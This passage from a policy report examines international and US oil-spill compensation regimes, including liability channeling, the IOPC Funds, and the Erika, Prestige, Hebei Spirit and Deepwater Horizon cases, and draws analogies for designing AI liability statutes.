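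| Total damage | Owner and insurer | 1992 Fund | Supplementary Fund | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 64.5 | 85.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 138.5 | 297 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 64.5 | 138.5 | 547 | 250 |

In a state that had not joined the Supplementary Fund, the SDR 500 million spill would leave SDR 297 million unpaid. Under the treaty, claimants share the available money in proportion to their accepted claims, so each would receive 40.6% of their claim.

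The shipowner pays only 8.6% of the largest loss that the three layers cover. The funds collect the rest, by the tonne, from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year, mostly refiners and other large users. Member states received 1.43 billion tonnes of such oil in 2024, so filling the second layer would cost about SDR 0.10 per tonne. Companies in India would pay 17% of the bill, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each, whichever member state the spill occurred in.

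Spreading the cost this widely makes it easy to bear, but it gives both shipowners and oil companies less reason to take care. A precaution that would reduce an SDR 500 million spill to SDR 100 million saves the shipowner nothing in liability, because both figures exceed its limit. The levy works like the flat premium in the earlier example, because a refiner that hires only the safest tankers pays the same rate per ton as one that hires the cheapest. Article III(4) also protects both refiners from victims' suits when they charter ships.

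Shipowners have since agreed to bear more of the cost of accidents involving small tankers, which have the lowest liability limits. Under a voluntary agreement called STOPIA, the owners of these ships reimburse the 1992 Fund until the owner's total reaches SDR 20 million. This puts more of the loss on the party that controls the ship, without making victims find a second defendant.

### What victims have received

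By the end of 2025 the compensation funds had been involved in more than 150 incidents since 1978 and had paid £823 million, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Elsewhere the IOPC Funds put the total at about $1 billion, roughly what the three layers together could pay for a single accident. Shipowners and their insurers paid further sums within their own limits. The Supplementary Fund, the third layer, has never paid a claim, so it is untested in a disaster.

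IOPC Funds' *Claims* reports that claimants settle out of court in "the great majority of cases", but gives no percentage. It also reports that disputes that reach the courts can take several years. Fifteen incidents remained open at the end of 2025, the oldest from 2002.

When the rules are clear and the insurer cooperates, the system can handle tens of thousands of small claims. After the tanker Princess Empress spilled oil in the Philippines in February 2023, the 1992 Fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office. By the end of 2025 the office had registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry. Within three years of the spill, 36,873 of them (90%) had led to a payment.

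The Fund has also paid where compulsory insurance failed completely. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago, spilling an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and almost two years later investigators still did not know who had owned it. By then the Fund had received 357 claims, assessed 236 and paid out about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (some $6.5 million). No company in Trinidad and Tobago received oil that counted toward the levy in 2024, so oil receivers in other countries are financing the payments.

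Cases like this one worry the Fund's director, who has warned about the growing "dark fleet" of unsafe and uninsured tankers. When one of these ships spills oil, the first layer of compensation is missing and oil receivers have to pay from the first dollar. An insurer can also fail after an accident. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* describes how the Bank of Greece revoked one insurer's license in 2018 for breaching solvency rules. The Fund then had to go to court to get its claim recognized in the liquidation.

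Disputes over what the convention covers also cause delays. In June 2018 the tanker Bow Jubail struck a jetty in Rotterdam and spilled about 217 tonnes of its own fuel. The ship was not carrying an oil cargo, and the parties disputed whether residues from earlier cargoes brought it under the tanker convention or a separate treaty on ships' fuel applied. By the end of 2025, more than seven years later, the Fund's experts had assessed only 20 of the 44 claims filed with the court's assessor. An AI statute would lead to similar disputes over which models count as frontier models and which losses count as AI accidents.

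### The Hebei Spirit

The largest test of the system so far came in South Korea, where a drifting crane barge punctured the anchored tanker Hebei Spirit and about 10,900 tonnes of crude escaped. The dates below come mainly from progress reports by the IOPC Funds (2016, 2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The barge strikes the tanker off Taean |
| June 2008 | A Korean law takes effect that lets the government pay assessed claims in full |
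| February 2009 | Court proceedings to limit the owner's liability begin |
| January 2013 | The court accepts 63,213 claims, worth 738 billion won, and rejects 64,270 |
| December 2013 | The deadline for suing the 1992 Fund passes, with 117,504 claimants having filed suits |
| March 2016 | 119,026 claims are over, through judgment, mediation or withdrawal |
| August 2019 | The Supreme Court rejects the last appeal |
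| September 2019 | The court distributes the owner's limitation fund |

Claimants asked for 4,227 billion won (about $3.7 billion), and the courts finally awarded 432.9 billion (about $381 million), or 10% of that. Many of the claims were small and came from fishermen and others who had trouble documenting their losses, according to Riviera's *Korea signs up to the Supplementary Fund*. Strict liability spared victims from proving that the owner was careless, but they still had to prove that the spill had cost them money.

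The limit caused a further delay. The owner's insurer and the 1992 Fund could together pay no more than 321.6 billion won, and the treaty required them to treat all claimants equally. While total losses were unknown, the Fund paid only 35% of each assessed loss, and later 50%, to avoid paying early claimants too much. The available money eventually covered 74% of what the courts awarded. Claimants with accepted losses did not have to wait for the rest because the Korean government used taxpayers' money to pay them in full and put its own claims last in the queue.

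South Korea has since joined the Supplementary Fund, whose ceiling would have covered the whole award. With that much money available, the Fund would have had little reason to hold back part of each payment.

The Fund recovered only about 2% of its claim through recourse. The tanker was at anchor when the barge hit it, and the Fund pursued the Samsung companies responsible for the barge and its tow. But Samsung Heavy Industries could limit its liability too. A court set the Fund's claim at 155.8 billion won including interest, and the Fund received 3.27 billion won in June 2021, according to the IOPC Funds (2021). A right of recourse gives a firm little reason to be careful when a separate rule caps its losses.

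### Shielded parties and ships steered from shore

Critics of channeling argue that it gives protected parties less reason to prevent spills, because victims must claim from the shipowner even when a manager's or charterer's carelessness caused the spill. *When an Autonomous Ship Spills Oil, Who Is Legally Protected?* (Koç University, 2026) summarizes a 2026 study of the convention in which Ayşegül Buğra Şar, of the university's law school, examines this criticism. Defenders usually reply that having a single party to claim against makes payment faster and more predictable. Buğra Şar adds that protected parties may still face recourse claims from the owner or the funds, as well as criminal or administrative penalties.

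The objection is stronger for some protected parties than for others. A seaman could never pay for a large spill, so victims lose little when he is shielded from suits, and his employer can still dismiss him. Exempting a large charterer removes a defendant that could pay victims and could help prevent accidents through its choice of ships, and the Hebei Spirit case suggests that recourse may be a poor substitute. Courts can impose criminal penalties on a careless firm whatever its assets, though enforcement is difficult when the ship, the spill and the people responsible are in different countries.

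Remotely operated ships raise the problem again. The convention does not mention the people who steer them, who may work on shore for the shipowner or an independent company. A court might treat them as crew, as people who perform services for the ship, or as outsiders whom victims can sue for negligence. The word "operator" in Article III(4) does not settle the matter, because it appears beside "charterer" and "manager" and so probably means the company that runs the ship as a business, not the person at the controls.

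The shipowner is strictly liable, so victims of a careless remote operator could claim from it in any case. The operator's status determines whether they can also sue the operator. This affects safety most if one company steers ships for many owners. If a fault in that company's software caused three spills, three shipowners would be liable, each up to its own limit, and the company might be immune from victims' suits. Channeling AI liability to the businesses that use a model would have a similar effect if one flaw caused accidents at many of them, unless they could recover the money from the developer.

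Buğra Şar recommends that, before such tankers become common, the IMO state explicitly whether remote operators are shielded from liability, because national courts could otherwise disagree. Shielding them might attract skilled people to the work, but it might also give them less reason to be careful. The IMO was still considering the question in August 2026.

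## The Erika and the Prestige: victims who sued past the shipowner

Two tankers that broke apart off western Europe each caused far more damage than the treaty money could cover. The Erika sank off Brittany in December 1999. It released some 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which affected about 400 km of French coast, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Erika* (2012). The Prestige sank off north-west Spain on November 19, 2002, after spilling about 63,200 tonnes that polluted Spain, France and Portugal. In both cases, governments and other victims pursued companies that channeling might have been expected to protect.

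The Supplementary Fund did not exist yet, so victims had only the owner's insurance and the 1992 Fund to draw on.

| | Erika | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's limit | €12.8 million | €22.8 million |
| Owner's limit plus 1992 Fund | €184.8 million | €171.5 million |
| Damage | About €500 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Share of each accepted claim paid at first | 50% | 15% |

The Erika damage figure is an estimate from ITIC's *Erika* (2024). The Prestige figure is the Spanish Supreme Court's award, reported in Insurance Journal's *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (2018). That award includes environmental and moral damage that the convention does not cover, so it overstates what the Fund could have accepted. The owners' limits came to less than 3% of the damage figure in each case. The combined ceiling was SDR 135 million both times, and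 the Prestige total is lower only because the euro had risen.

### Paying the Erika's victims

In 2000 nobody knew how large the Erika claims would be, so the Fund began by paying half of each accepted loss. It raised the share to 80% in January 2001 and to 100% in April 2003. A hotel owner with an accepted loss of €40,000 would have been entitled to €20,000 at first, another €12,000 from January 2001, and the remaining €8,000 from April 2003, more than three years after the spill.

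The Fund could pay other claimants in full because the two largest, the French government and the oil company Total, agreed to let everyone else collect first. Both had spent heavily on the clean-up, and the ship had been carrying Total's cargo. The Fund and the owner's insurer paid €129.7 million on 5,939 of 7,131 claims (IOPC Funds, 2019).

About €55 million of the available money went unspent, even though the damage far exceeded the ceiling. The French state no longer needed it because a criminal court had ordered Total and others to pay the state instead.

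### How French courts reached Total and RINA

French law lets victims join a criminal prosecution and claim damages in the same trial. Prosecutors charged Total, the men who ran the companies that owned and managed the Erika, and RINA, the classification society that had certified the ship as sound. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect and certify ships.

In January 2008 the Paris criminal court convicted all four and awarded about €192 million, including some €154 million for the state. Total paid most of the award that year while continuing to appeal. *France court upholds Total convictions over spill* (Juilliard, 2012) describes Total's offense as failing to deal with maintenance problems when it chartered a rusty 25-year-old tanker.

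The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in March 2010 but released Total from civil liability. It treated Total as the ship's charterer in practice, so the convention shielded the company unless it had been reckless and had known that pollution was likely. The judges found only negligence in Total's vetting, the checks an oil company makes before hiring a tanker. According to the CML CMI Database, they also concluded that Total had too little information to stop the ship from sailing and did not know that pollution was likely.

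RINA remained liable. The appeal judges held that channeling did not cover it, because a body certifying a ship does not "perform services for the ship" in the convention's sense.

France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, restored Total's civil liability on September 25, 2012, although its advocate general had argued that Total was not liable. The court held that the appeal judges were wrong to find no recklessness. Gard's *A sea change* reports that it denied all four defendants the protection of channeling. It did so under the recklessness exception, which looks very narrow on paper.

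The ruling is hard to reconcile with the convention's wording. A charterer that knew a ship would probably break up would be unlikely to load its own oil on it. Total knew that the tanker was old and that old tankers are riskier, but a higher risk does not necessarily make a disaster probable. But requiring proof of what a company's managers actually foresaw would protect the firms that asked the fewest questions. Courts often infer knowledge from what a professional in that position must have understood.

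Total's conviction also gave charterers a reason not to vet ships. The law did not require Total to vet them, but the criminal courts faulted it for following its own vetting procedure carelessly. A charterer that inspected nothing might have been harder to convict. If courts judged AI companies by their published safety policies, they could likewise discourage companies from publishing them, unless the law required such policies.

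By suing Total and RINA, victims won a kind of compensation that the Fund would not have paid. According to UNEP's summary, the Court of Cassation expressly recognized ecological damage, which local authorities and conservation groups had claimed. Some victims would therefore have had a reason to sue even if the Fund had been larger.

The Fund gained nothing from the judgment because it had signed a settlement with Total, RINA and the shipowner's insurer in October 2011. All four dropped their suits against one another and gave up any remaining rights. When the top court found Total reckless eleven months later, the Fund could no longer sue to recover what it had paid. Oil receivers in many countries therefore bore about €117 million of the cost, while RINA paid civil claimants €35.8 million under the appeal court's judgment.

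### Owners with one ship

Few victims had much to gain from pursuing the shipowners beyond their insurance, because each owner's main asset had sunk. The Erika belonged to Tevere Shipping and the Prestige to Mare Shipping, and each company existed to own a single tanker. Shipping groups commonly put every vessel in a separate company so that creditors of one company cannot take the ships of another.

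The convention penalizes reckless owners by removing their liability limit, but the penalty has little effect on a company with no assets left. Such a company is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, created deliberately through corporate structure.

An AI developer could use the same structure by placing a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. If a statute channeled liability to whichever company formally owned the model, victims' compensation would then depend almost entirely on how much insurance the statute required, unless it also made the parent company liable.

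### The Prestige and the suit against its inspector

By 2003 governments had told the Fund that losses from the Prestige might reach €1 billion. With €171.5 million available, the Fund could safely pay about 17% of every loss. It started at 15%, so a French fisherman with an accepted loss of €10,000 could at first collect only €1,500. The Fund later raised the share to 30%.

The Spanish government set aside about €250 million to compensate victims, so fishermen did not have to wait for the rest of their money. In return, victims gave up their own claims. This made the state the main claimant, with a large bill and the resources for a long legal fight.

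In 2003, Spain first sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the classification society that had certified the Prestige, in New York for about $1 billion. The United States had never joined the convention, so an American court looked like a way around it.

In January 2008 a federal judge dismissed Spain's case against ABS, holding that ABS performed services for the ship and that any suit belonged in a treaty country. An appeals court revived the case the next year because the treaty could not take away an American court's jurisdiction. The judge then ruled in 2010 that ABS owed Spain no duty of care. In August 2012 the appeals court ended the case on the narrower ground that, even if ABS owed such a duty, Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless.

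Four weeks later the French court ruled against RINA. Spain had spent nine years on its own case and recovered nothing. The two cases had different facts, but a classification society could not have told from the rulings whether channeling protected it. An AI statute would need to state whether outside evaluators who test a model share the developer's protection, or courts may split in the same way.

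The question is still open in France, where the Fund and the French state have sued ABS over the Prestige. A Bordeaux court held in February 2025 that both had sued too late, and both appealed. The Fund argues on appeal that the convention does not apply to civil suits against third parties such as ABS (IOPC Funds, 2025). The Fund thus wants courts to read channeling narrowly so that it can seek recourse from more companies.

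### The Spanish judgment against the insurer

Spain's criminal courts gave victims of the Prestige spill another route to compensation. A court in La Coruña acquitted the ship's master, Apostolos Mangouras, of an environmental crime in 2013. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2016, convicted him of causing the pollution through recklessness, and held the owner and its insurer liable. It left a later court to set the damages. Mangouras asked the Supreme Court to set the judgment aside, arguing that it breached his right to a defense (IOPC Funds, 2016).

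Neither the retired sea captain nor the shipowner could pay €1.5 billion. The ship's insurer, the London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association (the London Club), could pay a good deal, and its policy covered oil pollution up to $1 billion. The Spanish courts held it liable up to that limit, and Spain set out to collect about €855 million.

That was more than 37 times the owner's limit under the convention. The Spanish ruling thus removed the insurer's own right to that limit, which the treaty appears to grant explicitly. The Club had already deposited the €22.8 million. Any further payment depended on the policy, which contained a clause that made the extra cover nearly worthless to victims.

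Under the "pay to be paid" clause, the Club owes nothing until the shipowner has paid the claim in full. For a solvent owner, this affects little more than timing, because the owner pays and the Club reimburses it. Mare Shipping could not pay €855 million, so under the policy the Club would never owe the money. The convention stops an insurer from using such a clause against victims, but only up to the amount of insurance it makes compulsory.

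The policy also sent all disputes to arbitration in London under English law. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *The Kingdom of Spain and another v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association*, an arbitrator decided in 2013 that Spain and France, which had never signed the policy, had to arbitrate if they wanted to claim under it. He also decided that the pay-first clause defeated their claims. The reasoning is that someone who asks for the benefit of a contract must accept its conditions.

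Spain asked the English courts to enforce its own judgment anyway. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the London arbitration could not block recognition of the Spanish ruling, according to Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim in Galicia Oil* (2022). The English courts still refused, giving priority to the earlier arbitration awards on grounds of public policy, and in May 2025 the UK Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, as Law360's *Prestige* (2025) reports.

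The Club had meanwhile brought its own arbitration claims against Spain and France. In 2023 two further arbitrators found that both states had breached their duty to arbitrate by suing in Spain, and owed the Club compensation. The High Court accepted that arbitrators could make such an award against a state, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in December 2024 and set the awards aside.

On October 28, 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled for the Club. Spain can no longer collect the €855 million through the English courts and now faces a bill of its own, the amount of which has not yet been set (González 2026, *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige*). The Club had asked for the full €855 million to protect itself in case Spain and France sued in another country (González 2026, *Vuelve el bumerán del Prestige*).

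If Spain persuaded a court elsewhere in Europe to seize €100 million of the Club's money, then under the Club's argument Spain would owe the Club the same amount in London. Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* describes the ruling as giving London insurers greater protection from claimants who ignore arbitration clauses. González (2026) reports in *La última sentencia del Prestige blinda a la industria frente a acciones* that British insurers and shipowners welcomed the ruling.

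The Spanish judgment therefore still exists but has little practical value in the insurer's home country. Twenty-four years after the spill, the insurer has not paid the main sum in dispute. Its position is easier to defend than it may look, because it sold a policy with a pay-first clause and would presumably have charged a higher premium for unconditional cover of $1 billion. A legislature that wants victims to benefit from a large AI policy would have to forbid such clauses for the whole amount of cover it requires, and decide in advance which country's courts can enforce payment.

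### Did most victims get paid without suing?

Defenders of the tanker system point out that claimants do not have to prove fault and, according to the guide by IGP&I, IOPC Funds and ITOPF, mostly do not need lawyers or courts. Measured by number of claims, the Erika case largely supports them. The Fund and the insurer paid on 83% of claims. Only about 800 claimants sued them or the shipowner, and many of those later settled. Fishermen and hotel owners received full payment of their accepted losses more than nine years before the Court of Cassation ruled.

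The defense is much weaker when measured in money. The €129.7 million was about a quarter of the estimated damage. The state recovered most of its share by suing Total, and the smaller claimants were paid in full only because the state and Total had agreed to be paid last. Without such an agreement, the Fund would have had to hold back part of every payment, as it later did after the Hebei Spirit spill.

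For the Prestige, the defense works only if Spanish taxpayers count as part of the system. All the treaty money equals about 11% of the damages the Spanish courts awarded. Leaving out environmental and moral damage would raise that percentage, but the treaty money still falls more than 80% short of the governments' early estimate of €1 billion. Spanish fishermen avoided a long wait because they were paid by their government, which then spent two decades in court trying to get its money back.

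Spain's lawsuits over the Prestige in New York and London have so far recovered nothing. France recovered most of its Erika costs because Total was solvent, was based in France and paid soon after the first verdict. Victims who sue someone other than the party named as liable need a defendant with money and a court with power over that defendant.

Governments responded to the two spills by creating the Supplementary Fund. The total then available would have covered all of the estimated Erika damage. At the exchange rate used for the Prestige, the total would have been about €950 million, nearly two-thirds of the Spanish award. Spain would have had far less reason to pursue the inspector and the insurer, though it could still have sued for environmental harm that no layer of the system covers.

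## The United States after the Exxon Valdez: wider liability and the record of spills

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. The following year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which gave the United States its own system for oil spills. The Act imposes strict liability and compulsory cover, as the tanker conventions do, but it makes several parties liable and gives nobody else immunity from victims' suits.

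### More liable parties and weaker limits

The Act, in Title 33 of the U.S. Code, makes a ship's owner, its operator and any bareboat charterer (a party that hires a ship without a crew and runs it as its own) liable for a spill. Each can owe the full amount. In 2010 Congress extended liability to the cargo's owner for most oil carried in single-hulled tankers after that year. This gives oil companies a financial reason to hire safer ships, which the conventions' flat levy does not.

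Victims can recover lost profits even if the oil damaged someone else's property, and governments can claim for lost taxes and harm to natural resources. The defenses resemble those in the conventions, but a defendant cannot blame its own contractors, and it can blame anyone else only if it took precautions against what outsiders might foreseeably do. Even then, it must pay the victims first and pursue the third party afterwards. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from avoiding liability by blaming a deployer that had signed its terms of service.

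The Coast Guard designates the source of the spill, so victims don't have to work out at the start which of these parties to sue. Most claimants apply first to the party responsible for that source or to its guarantor, the firm that has promised to pay on its behalf. If the claim is denied or still unsettled after 90 days, the claimant can go to court or to a federal trust fund. This gives victims a single place to apply, which is one of the main attractions of channeling, without shielding anyone from liability.

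The American liability limits are higher than those in the conventions. For the 100,000-ton tanker in the earlier example, the convention limit is about $90 million, while the original American limit, at $1,200 a ton, was $120 million. In 2006 Congress raised the rate to $1,900 a ton for double-hulled tankers and $3,000 for single-hulled ones, according to the U.S. Code, which made the limit for this ship $190 million or $300 million, depending on its hull. Inflation adjustments have since raised the lower rate to $2,500 (33 C.F.R. § 138.230).

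A defendant can also lose the American liability limit more easily than the limit in the conventions. It loses the limit if the spill was caused by gross negligence or by a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule, even if an employee or contractor committed the breach. It also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the clean-up. Shipowners therefore have more reason to follow safety rules than the fines alone would give them, because one breach can make them liable for the whole loss. States can impose additional liability, so an owner that keeps its federal limit may still owe more under state law.

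The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays when the responsible party is unknown, cannot pay or has reached its liability limit. A tax of five cents a barrel originally financed it. The government stopped collecting the tax when the fund reached $1 billion and resumed in July 1994 after several large spills, according to Maritime Reporter's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*. Like the conventions' levy, the tax did not depend on how safe the ship was.

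Daniel Sheehan, who ran the fund for the Coast Guard, told a 1996 hearing that half of the cases requiring its money were "mystery spills" with no known culprit. At the same hearing, Representative Tillie Fowler complained that a company in her district had spent more than two years and tens of thousands of dollars pursuing a claim and was by then in litigation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997).

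### The certificates that the clubs would not guarantee

Most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility to use American ports. To get one, the owner or operator must show that it could pay up to its liability limit through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own assets. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without a certificate. As under the conventions, victims can claim directly from the guarantor, which cannot use its disputes with the shipowner as a defense. The guarantor owes no more than the amount it guaranteed.

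A spill in January 1994 showed why certificates mattered. The barge Morris J. Berman leaked oil off San Juan, Puerto Rico, and its owner had far too little money or insurance to cover the costs, which some people put at $100 million or more. That July the Coast Guard issued new rules and gave tankers until December 28 to comply.

The protection and indemnity clubs, which insure most of the world's shipping, refused to act as guarantors. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice to that club's members, explained that its board would not submit to direct action by pollution claimants. The club's lawyers worried that an American court might hold it directly liable merely because it had written letters supporting a member's application. Shipping companies also feared unlimited liability. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996) replied that this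 risk came from the Act itself and had nothing to do with certificates.

The clubs argued that the Act's risks were uninsurable, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. Their threat not to participate raised fears about American oil imports, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* described the feared outcome as a "train wreck". Some shipowners wanted a government-funded insurance facility. The Coast Guard expected other guarantors to appear, but estimated that the program would cost $450 million a year in the worst case.

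New guarantors appeared, mostly in Bermuda. Days before the deadline, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply* (1994) still argued that the government was endangering a vital commodity, but acknowledged that tankers would keep coming. Two of the new firms, First Line and Shoreline, soon backed 53% of tanker certificates, according to The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda firms backing half of all tankers carrying oil to US*. By 1996 Sheehan put the program's actual cost at about $70 million a year, less than a sixth of the worst-case estimate.

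Certificates were cheap largely because the clubs kept insuring the same ships. If a First Line client caused a $150 million spill, victims could claim the money directly from First Line, and the shipowner would immediately have to repay First Line in full. The owner would then claim from its club, which covered oil pollution up to $500 million. First Line would lose money only if the owner could not pay and the club refused to.

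The arrangement also dealt with the "pay to be paid" clause that later defeated Spain's claim after the Prestige spill. Some guarantors asked the clubs to treat a guarantor's payment as if the member had made it, and West of England's board agreed to do so. A shipowner's bankruptcy would then no longer prevent the club from reimbursing the guarantor, although the club could still rely on other defenses in its policy. The Coast Guard refused to let guarantors use those defenses against victims, so guarantors bore the risk of paying victims without being reimbursed.

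Competition soon reduced prices further. A company called SIGCo replaced First Line at the end of 1996 and led the market by January 1998, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998). Managers from three clubs had helped set up SIGCo, although the clubs themselves still refused to be guarantors. As of October 1998, Shoreline had received no claims, according to Mulrenan's *Shoreline still free of claims* (1998).

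Insurers' warnings that a mandate is unworkable therefore deserve some skepticism, but an AI mandate would have less existing insurance to build on. The Bermuda firms added a guarantee to $500 million of existing cover from established mutuals. Frontier AI developers have no such mutuals, so a guarantor would have to bear far more of the risk itself.

The certificates helped get clean-ups paid for more than they improved safety. When a barge spilled oil off Rhode Island in January 1996, its guarantor promptly paid for the clean-up and opened a claims office. Sheehan also told Congress that shipping companies were maintaining their fleets better and that his inspectors had noticed, but he was defending his own program, and the inspectors could not tell which part of the Act had caused the improvement. Some guarantors had little reason to distinguish careful owners from careless ones; one bonding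 scheme for dry cargo ships charged $1,000 per ship.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Act's largest test was the 2010 spill from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded on April 20, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days. BP ran the well and owned 65% of it, and Anadarko and MOEX owned the rest. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

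For an offshore well, the Act places liability on whoever holds the lease or permit. The Coast Guard designated BP as the responsible party for the oil from the well, and BP accepted. Fishermen and hotel owners therefore soon knew to send their claims to BP, without waiting for a court to decide which company had caused the explosion.

The Environmental Law Institute explains that BP's liability for clean-up had no limit, but its liability for damages was capped at $75 million unless gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill. BP promised early on to pay all legitimate claims and formally waived the cap in October 2010. The waiver may not have cost BP much, because a federal judge later found the company grossly negligent.

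In June 2010, under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took over the claims of individuals and businesses that August. By March 2012 his office had paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 claimants, roughly six times as much as the international tanker funds have paid since 1978.

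Claimants who had received an emergency payment could take a final $5,000, or $25,000 for a business, with little further paperwork. In return, they gave up the right to sue BP and the other companies involved. These agreements gave BP, one claimant at a time, the protection from further suits that a channeling law would impose on everyone. Other victims waited longer. A class settlement replaced Feinberg's program in 2012, and BP contested how it worked until the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in December 2014.

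Victims were paid because BP was rich enough to cover a total bill that it put at about $65 billion by 2018, including clean-up and penalties. The law had required offshore operators to show that they could pay $35 million, or up to $150 million where the government judged the risk to be higher. At the time, the trust fund could spend no more than $1 billion on a single accident. If a small company had run the well and gone bankrupt, its required cover and the trust fund together would have provided at most $1.15 billion. That is less than a fifth of what Feinberg's office paid, and it would also have had to pay for the clean-up.

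BP recovered little of its cost from the other companies. Anadarko and MOEX, which together owned 35% of the well, settled for about $5.1 billion, or 8% of BP's eventual bill. Two equipment suppliers, Cameron and Weatherford, paid another $325 million. The judge assigned 30% of the fault to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, but BP had promised in its drilling contract to cover Transocean for pollution from the well, and the judge enforced most of that promise. The promise did not cover the $1.4 billion Transocean paid in civil and criminal penalties to the government.

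The Act allowed claims against several companies, but contracts still concentrated most of the liability on BP. The AI contracts described earlier tend to shift liability toward the deployer instead. A law that makes several parties liable may therefore need to limit how far they can shift the cost by contract.

### Spills fell under both systems

Tankers now spill oil far less often than they did in the 1970s. The yearly averages below come from ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), which counts accidental spills of at least seven tonnes worldwide, excluding those caused by war.

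| Period | Spills per year | Spills over 700 tonnes per year | Total oil spilled (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 45.4 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 35.8 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

The number of spills fell by more than 90% between the 1970s and the 2010s, although the oil trade grew overall. The true decline may be steeper, because records of smaller spills from the early decades are incomplete. Tonnage is a less reliable measure of safety, since one wreck can dominate the total. The tanker Sanchi, lost off Shanghai in 2018, accounts for about 70% of the oil spilled in the 2010s. The number of spills is now low but has stopped falling, with six in 2025.

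Worldwide spill counts show no clear fall after either change in liability law. The first tanker convention took effect in 1975, and large spills averaged 25.6 a year in the first half of the 1970s and 23.4 in the second. They then dropped from 32 in 1979 to 4 in 1982, around the time a recession reduced the oil trade. Two-thirds of the fall in the yearly average between the 1970s and the 2010s had happened by the 1980s, before the American Act, so the Act can't explain that part.

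Spills of all recorded sizes averaged 35.8 a year worldwide from 1985 to 1989 and 38.8 from 1991 to 1994, just after the Act. The average fell to 27.8 in the second half of the 1990s. These figures are a weak test of the Act because most of the spills happened outside the United States.

Coast Guard records show that tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after 1990, and none has since spilled as much there as the Exxon Valdez. But the years just before the Act were unusually bad. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, the tanker Mega Borg exploded and burned off Texas in June 1990. Spills would probably have fallen from that peak even without the Act, so simply comparing the years before and after it exaggerates its effect.

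### Double hulls, inspections, navigation and liability

Three safety measures and the certificate deadline all took effect in 1994, so their effects on spills cannot be separated using annual totals. New tankers needed double hulls from January, according to the National Academies. In April, the Coast Guard began choosing ships to inspect based on the records of their owners, flag states and classification societies, and publishing the names of the worst performers. Oil companies also started sharing their tanker inspection reports through a common database that year, as INTERTANKO's *Consensus Building* describes. The certificate deadline followed in December.

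Groundings caused 30% of spills in the 1970s but only 8% since 2010. This is consistent with the spread of satellite navigation, better charts and double hulls, since a ship with a second hull may run aground without losing oil. Hull failures became a much smaller share of spills after the 1990s, as one would expect if inspectors and oil companies were forcing worn-out ships out of service. Collisions have caused about 36% of spills since 2010, a larger share than in some earlier decades.

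Double hulls have the best direct evidence. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage*, studied accidents in American waters from 2001 to 2008 and found that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 20% to 62%, depending on the type of vessel. But tankers last for decades, so double hulls spread slowly through the fleet. They therefore explain the decline after 2000 better than they explain the improvement in the mid-1990s.

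Liability may have worked partly through these other measures. An owner who could lose everything in a spill has more reason to maintain its ships, and an oil company worried about lawsuits has more reason to inspect a tanker before hiring it. By May 1992, according to MarineLink's *Oil Pollution Act Spurs World Oil Industry To Drop Substandard Tankers*, the Act was already leading the industry to rethink how it designed, hired and operated tankers. The double-hull deadline had not yet arrived, but owners were already preparing for it. The Act also contained the double-hull rule, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) notes, so even a clear effect of the Act might not be due to liability.

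Comparing the United States with the convention countries does not solve the problem, because many of the same tankers serve both. A ship built with a double hull to meet American rules is also safer off France or Japan. The International Maritime Organization also adopted its own double-hull standards, and the conventions' liability limits rose in 1996 and 2003. American law may therefore have reduced spills in countries that channel liability, which would hide any advantage the American approach had over the conventions.

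Shielding charterers and ship managers from victims' suits did not prevent a large fall in spills, and making several parties liable did not stop tankers from getting insurance or serving American ports. Channeling could still have had a moderate effect on safety, good or bad, that the worldwide totals do not show. Detecting it would require comparing similar ships that faced the same inspections but different liability rules.

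## Shipowners' mutual insurers and ship safety

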